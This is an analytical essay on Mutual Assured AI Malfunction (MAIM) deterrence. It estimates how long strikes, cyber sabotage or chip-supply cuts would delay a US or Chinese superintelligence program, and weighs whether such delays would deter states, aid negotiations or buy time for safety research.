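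The delay also depends on how concentrated a country's compute was before the strike. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that China will centralise its compute in clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the Americans. If a leading project already used most of its country's compute, pooling the surviving chips would restore much less of its former capacity. For example, if the project used 60% of the country's compute for research and an attack destroyed 90% of the total, receiving nine tenths of the remainder would give it only 15% of its former research compute.

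CSIS also expects China to conceal its strengths and weaknesses. An attacker might then believe it had destroyed 90% of China's compute when it had destroyed only 70%. China would have three times as much compute left as the attacker thought, which would matter most in the first year, before many replacement chips arrived.

### How much would research slow down?

The delay is hardest to estimate when AI does much of the research, because losing the chips also means losing the AI labor that runs on them. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the Iran war was much less likely to disrupt labor and data than compute, but its point about labor holds only for human labor.

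In the simulation, research speeds up with compute, but with diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute. Losing half the compute then reduces the pace to 71% of normal, losing 90% to 32%, and losing 99% to 10%. Destroying the last tenth of the compute slows research slightly more than destroying the first half. This is another reason repeated attacks work better than a single one.

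The effect could be large once AI can do research without people. Redwood Research's median guess is that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, in the first year after AI fully automates the research at an AI company. If research continued at that pace, a tenfold loss of compute would cause a delay of only two months. But if the pace followed the square-root rule, it would fall from six orders of magnitude a year to about 1.9. A project three months from its goal would then be delayed by about 13 months, and one a year away by about two years and eight months.

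These figures exclude new chips, which would shorten the delay. They also exclude better algorithms, which would let the surviving chips run more or better AI researchers, so the pace of research would partly recover even without new chips. The simulation includes both effects, and its limit of about three years for a late attack seems reasonable. But the delay could be several times shorter if research depends mostly on good ideas, which people and a few AI agents can supply, or longer if progress depends on experiments at nearly full scale, which a program can't run on a tenth of its chips.

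Human researchers would also keep the pace of research from falling below a minimum. For Anthropic in late 2026, the larger of the earlier estimates puts that minimum at about half the normal pace, not counting the loss of experiments. The minimum would matter less in a program whose research had sped up tenfold.

### Other estimates

Almost no one had tried to estimate this delay before the simulation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, lists about 400 open research questions. One is how long a state would need to make its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of AI capability from different starting points. The simulation estimates the last of these, but it takes the supply of chips and data centers from forecasts.

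*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a simpler rule of thumb, that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years, or half to one full generation of models. A 90% loss leaves a tenth of the compute, so the rule can serve as a check on the table above. It roughly agrees with the table's 13 to 25 months for an advance one year away, if research continues at a third of its normal pace or better. This is only mildly reassuring, because the rule describes a stable gap between two countries rather than the confusion after an attack.

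*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence could slow the most advanced systems for a while but probably could not halt progress, because better algorithms, better hardware and new ways to train across many sites would eventually let developers pass the current frontier without big data centers. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a project with a tenth of today's compute could match today's frontier in about two years without any new chips, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, the first project would need almost six years and the second more than eleven.

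*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a much longer estimate for a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips. According to the paper, the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and a moratorium might delay such AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or research. The paper still recommends these controls as helpful additions, including rules requiring AI models to refuse to speed up AI research.

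This doesn't contradict the simulation, because a moratorium would cover every country and last as long as governments enforced it, whereas damaged factories would reopen after some years and factories elsewhere would expand in the meantime. But a delay of decades also requires that algorithms improve slowly or that dangerous AI is still very far off. If dangerous AI needed a thousand times more effective compute than exists today, better algorithms alone would supply it in about 17 years if their efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, and in just over six years if it tripled each year.

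The length of the delay matters to MAIM because strikes on compute only postpone smarter-than-human AI in the simulation, whereas MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that a deterrence regime like this assumes successful sabotage prevents it. Barnett and Scher add that sabotage is probably easiest while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. If developers learned to make the same progress with far fewer, the remaining clusters would be harder to detect, and the same number of strikes would cause a shorter delay.

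### Likely delays in the four cases

The ranges below estimate how long a strike would delay a country's next big AI advance. They are judgements informed by the calculations and the simulation. They apply to a country like the United States or China that keeps its model weights and most of its researchers, wants to rebuild, and is one or two years from that advance when the attack comes.

If a country loses a few large sites, the simple calculation gives a delay of weeks. The range extends to three months because the attack might interrupt a large training run, which engineers would need time to move to other chips. If the country loses most of its compute but still gets new chips, the calculation gives one to four months. The actual delay would be longer because investors might withdraw, the country would probably also lose some half-finished data centers, and research would slow.

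The range for a country without new chips comes mainly from the table of algorithmic progress above. Pooling compute could bring the delay below a year if the leading project had used only a small part of the country's compute before the attack. For repeated attacks, the lower end assumes the attacker gives up after a year or so, and the upper end is the top of the simulation's range. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, about three years would be a more realistic maximum in both cases.

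| Case of loss | What limits recovery | Likely delay | What could make it longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few large sites | Moving the work to other chips | Up to 3 months | The leading project had nearly all its chips there |
| Most national compute, but new chips arrive | Powered data halls and continued investment | 3 to 18 months | Damage to the grid, or a collapse in funding |
| Most national compute, and few or no new chips | Chip supply | 1 to 4 years | Research that depends on very large experiments |
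| Repeated destruction of new sites | How long the attacker continues | 2 to 5 years | Attacks that never stop |

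## Would the delay be worth having?

A few months' delay could be worth a great deal to a state that is about to fall hopelessly behind a rival. It would be worth much less to a state that wanted time for a treaty or for safety research, because an attack would make both harder. Few people in the debate over MAIM expect sabotage to stop a determined program permanently. They disagree about whether the threat of a delay would deter a state, and about what would happen if someone carried out the threat.

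### The case for the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja do not estimate how long a program would need to rebuild. They answer critics by arguing that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. In their scenario, a state races ahead despite every warning, and its rivals respond with sabotage in stages of increasing severity. Each stage shows how far the rivals are willing to go and gives the racing state a chance to stop. Even if nobody attacks, that state has to put money and engineers into defenses, which leaves less for research. If it fortifies its data centers and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn that it wants dominance and have better grounds for stronger action.

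This argument depends more on a credible threat than on lasting damage. Sabotage only has to delay the program until the rivals can take the next step. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would press on at all costs if it expected such a response. They also argue that states would be tempted to attack a bid for dominance with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely.

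But the threat's credibility depends partly on how much damage an attack would do, since a leader who expects to lose six months has less reason to give in than one who expects to lose five years. In a related objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope no attack comes.

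A state that stops training loses less than one that is attacked, however, because it keeps its data centers and can go on serving customers. An attack on 80% of American compute at the end of 2025 would have destroyed roughly $300 billion worth of data centers, based on the earlier figure of $19 billion for a 500 MW site. The prospect of such a loss gives a state some reason to stop, though it may still gamble that no attack will come.

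### Why a delay may not deter

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will end up worse off even if the plan succeeds. An attack that only delays a program is weak denial, and Abecassis doubts that it would deter a state that believes its survival depends on superintelligence. The attacker would have to add punishment, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI, which would be much closer to ordinary war. In MAIM's favor, Abecassis notes that leaders often avoid risk, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment may deter them even when the expected gain is larger.

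Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild destroyed data centers and move its training elsewhere, so an attacker can't be confident of success. The attacker also risks retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If so, their threat to attack would be weak, however much damage an attack could do.

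The number of targets further weakens the threat. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The strike simulation described in the previous section puts the number of targets at several dozen, but some of those sites have many separate buildings.

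Strikes only delayed superintelligence in that simulation, so its author thinks relying on them for an indefinite standoff would be very risky. Cyberattacks or economic sanctions might still be deterrents, but nobody has modeled them in the same way.

### Four uses for the time

Whether a delay is long enough depends on what the attacker wants it for. The times in this table are rough judgements.

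| Purpose | Time needed | Who has to be delayed | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catching up | More than the attacker's lag, perhaps 6 to 12 months | The leader | Retaliation against the attacker's own compute |
| Negotiating limits | Weeks for a temporary freeze, 1 to 3 years for a treaty with inspections | Both sides | Distrust after the attack |
| Safety research | Unknown, possibly years | Every leading developer | Safety researchers need chips too |
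| Preventing a decisive lead | At least the leader's head start, perhaps a few months | The leader | Recognising the danger in time |

Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. If that is still roughly right, a strike that delayed the United States by a year would put China about six months ahead, provided China's program carried on as before. But the United States gets far more new chips than China, so it could retake the lead once it had rebuilt.

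Negotiations usually take longer. Hendrycks and colleagues take as their model the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defenses against each other's missiles and took two and a half years to negotiate. A crisis can speed up talks. The partial ban on nuclear tests came less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the governments had been discussing a ban since 1958. In neither case had one side recently bombed the other. A strike might therefore leave time to finish talks that were already well advanced, but probably not to start and finish new ones.

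MAIM's supporters think the threat of an attack matters more to diplomacy than the attack itself. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage could be one. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its rival has gone too far, but under MAIM it gets them by threatening to attack a rival that has gone too far. Spying could provide enough information at first, though a threat based on poor intelligence would be less convincing.

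Safety researchers would gain less than the length of the delay suggests. *Against racing to AGI* counts extra time for technical and social safeguards as a main benefit of deterrence. But it also describes a common argument that safety research depends on frontier models, both as objects of study and as research assistants. Destroying chips would then slow safety research as well. Suppose superintelligence is *T* months away, an attack delays it by *D* months, and safety research continues at a fraction *s* of its normal pace. Researchers then get the equivalent of *s*(*T* + *D*) months of work instead of *T*, so they gain only if

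*s* > *T*/(*T* + *D*).

If superintelligence was a year away and the attack delayed it by another year, safety research would have to keep more than half its pace for the delay to be worth having. If superintelligence was three months away and the delay was 13 months, a fifth of its pace would be enough. The formula leaves out what the government would do with the time. The simulation's author expects an attacked state to put its project under military control and prioritize capabilities that would help it defeat the attacker.

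A short delay could be most valuable just before one state gains a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without people. They suggest that a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a state that started three months before its rival would make 30 months' worth of progress while the rival made three. Delaying its start by three months would prevent that whole gap. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay makes the same general point, that the gap in capability matters more than the gap in time.

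An attack two years earlier would probably have to hit chip factories to have much effect by then. That early, a government would have little evidence that such an extreme step was necessary. But waiting is also risky. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack.

### When both sides lose compute

An attacker that wants to catch up cares about relative delay, which is the target's delay minus the attacker's own. The attacker's delay could be large if the target retaliates or if the attack damages factories that both countries depend on. If the United States is *L* months ahead of China, and an exchange of attacks delays the United States by *A* months and China by *B*, the American lead becomes *L* − *A* + *B*. The first superintelligence anywhere is delayed by *A* or *L* + *B* months, whichever is smaller.

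This made-up example starts with an American lead of six months.

| What happens | American delay | Chinese delay | Who leads afterwards | First superintelligence delayed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China hits American data centers, with no retaliation | 12 months | None | China, by 6 months | 6 months |
| The United States hits Chinese data centers in return | 12 months | 12 months | United States, by 6 months | 12 months |
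| The United States also cuts off China's chip supply | 12 months | 30 months | United States, by 24 months | 12 months |
| China hits American data centers and Taiwan's chip factories, with no retaliation | 30 months | 18 months | China, by 6 months | 24 months |

An attack on the leader alone can't delay the first superintelligence by more than the follower's lag, because the follower keeps working. That makes it a poor way to gain time for safety research, even if it works perfectly as a way for the follower to catch up. Attacking Taiwan's factories as well would delay everyone much longer but would not improve China's position in this example.

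The simulation's author thinks that a Chinese first strike would be nearly infeasible. China would have to hit more targets than the United States would, with forces less able to operate far from home. An attack on the American chip supply would also reduce China's own, and American retaliation in kind would leave China further behind.

A nuclear-armed country without a frontier program would have no such compute to lose. The simulation's author suggests that such a country might threaten both leaders to gain time for negotiation. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country like Russia might go further and start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' programs or stealing their models.

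### Retaliation and resolve

Wildeford and Delaney describe an American alternative to accepting MAIM. The United States would promise massive retaliation, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for China to tell how advanced they were. They admit that this is risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreement on what would trigger an attack. A government that had publicly promised to retaliate would find it hard to do nothing after losing its largest data centers.

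An attack could also make the target more determined. Iraq expanded its nuclear program in secret after the Osirak raid. An attack on AI data centers would show a government that its rival considered the technology decisive, and officials who had doubted that superintelligence was worth the cost would find it harder to argue for restraint. The government might take over the leading companies, since it would need to pool the surviving chips and pay for new data centers. The simulation's author considers nationalization very likely after a major attack, partly because the fears that lead one state to strike would already be pushing the other towards state control.

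Some governments abandon a project after an attack, as Syria's seems to have done with its reactor. Wildeford and Delaney think anti-war feeling could push a democracy's leaders towards a settlement, but opponents could portray any settlement as giving in to blackmail. A state close to its goal, with most of its researchers and models intact, would have more reason to continue than Syria did.

### Buried, scattered and hidden data centers

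A state that feared a second attack could try to put its next data center underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, or six to ten years instead of the usual two. They put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise pay for chips. Cooling would be a difficult engineering problem at that scale, and the site would be extremely hard to expand later if the project needed ten times as many chips.

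The slow construction may be an even bigger drawback than the cost. If the largest training clusters kept growing 2.5-fold a year, like the amount of compute sold, they would grow almost 40-fold in the four extra years. Newer chips would let the buried site do more with the same space and power, but it would probably be too small for frontier training by the time it opened. It could still protect weights and run existing models.

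Depth would not protect the site from hackers or disloyal staff either. Rivals could also sabotage it during the years of construction, or threaten other targets unless the work stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build such fortifications, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses. They fear that even rumors of a fortified project would alarm rivals.

Mazarr recommends almost the opposite, that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, add spare capacity, and keep the ability to retaliate. Both countries would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller, also of RAND, want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting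 Stability*, 2026).

Resilience makes an attack less tempting because the attacker gains less from it. But on MAIM's assumptions, resilience could make a frightened rival more dangerous, because if limited sabotage no longer works, that rival may have to choose between submitting and fighting a much larger war. Mazarr's plan therefore depends on both sides believing that a lead in AI would not let either dominate the other.

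Spreading computing over many sites is quicker than building underground. A project could split 500 MW of computing among 25 sites of 20 MW each, some of them inside ordinary commercial data centers. It would have trouble training a very large new model this way, but could do most of its other work. An attacker might know where all the data centers were without knowing which of them the project was using. The attacker would have to destroy more civilian property to cause the same delay, and would know less about what was left.

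Secrecy also makes a mistaken attack more likely. *Against racing to AGI* describes a hypothetical state that considers firing missiles at a rival's data center because it wrongly believes the rival is training the most advanced model yet there. The rival may have prompted this mistake by starting to hide its work. Mazarr quotes a warning from an earlier RAND essay about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity.

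Barnett and Scher describe narrow conditions for a stable standoff. Security has to be strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. After an attack, the target would probably tighten its security far beyond that point. The standoff could therefore break down after the first attack if it depended on rivals seeing each other's progress.

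### Can sabotage be repeated?

Covert sabotage has an advantage over missiles because the victim may not notice it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so an attack could pass for an ordinary fault. The frequent breakdowns in Reflection AI's Beam run show that faults are common, which would make sabotage harder to spot, but also that engineers are used to recovering from them. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely, so they may notice the damage well before training ends and return to an earlier checkpoint.

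Cyberattacks also tend to work less well over time, because each one can reveal the flaw it used, which the victim then repairs. The simulation's author expects companies to respond to a few serious incidents by disconnecting their most sensitive clusters from outside networks and screening staff more carefully. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a well-funded project could use large numbers of AI agents to find and fix its own security flaws. If defenses against hackers and spies became good enough, missiles would be the only threat left, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. But attackers will have AI too, and nobody knows which side will gain more from it.

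This creates a problem for MAIM's gradual escalation, because smaller attacks warn the target but also let it learn how to defend itself. A state that saved its best cyberattack for the most dangerous moment would delay the target longer, but it would give no warning and so deter nobody beforehand.

Abecassis has watched players try sabotage in two tabletop exercises about an AI race between the United States and China. The players often slowed each other down, but Abecassis has not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even strikes stop AI development in a game. The results of such games mostly reflect what the players and organizers believe about sabotage, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work.

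### Disagreements that evidence could narrow

The value of a delay depends heavily on whether AI progress has a decisive threshold. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks countries will often need years to turn better AI into real power. If he is right, a delay of a few months would not be worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to quickly open a large gap between the leader and its followers. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed gives them some support, but that is far less than the tenfold speed-up in their scenario. Their case would be much stronger if progress kept accelerating and followers fell further behind.

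Even with a threshold, an attacker needs time to react. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion could outrun any response, perhaps within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Redwood Research's guess of a millionfold gain in effective compute during the first year is about threefold a month, which might leave a rival time to act if it noticed early. The companies' data from their own automated research would help here, but they keep much of it secret.

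It is also unclear whether governments would attack. Mazarr saw little sign in early 2026 that American or Chinese officials feared a sudden strategic defeat. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash have begun to set out the factors that would make such an attack more or less likely. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls on the American government to study whether diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from building human-level AI first. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

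In the closest precedent, from the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program before it could produce a bomb. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.
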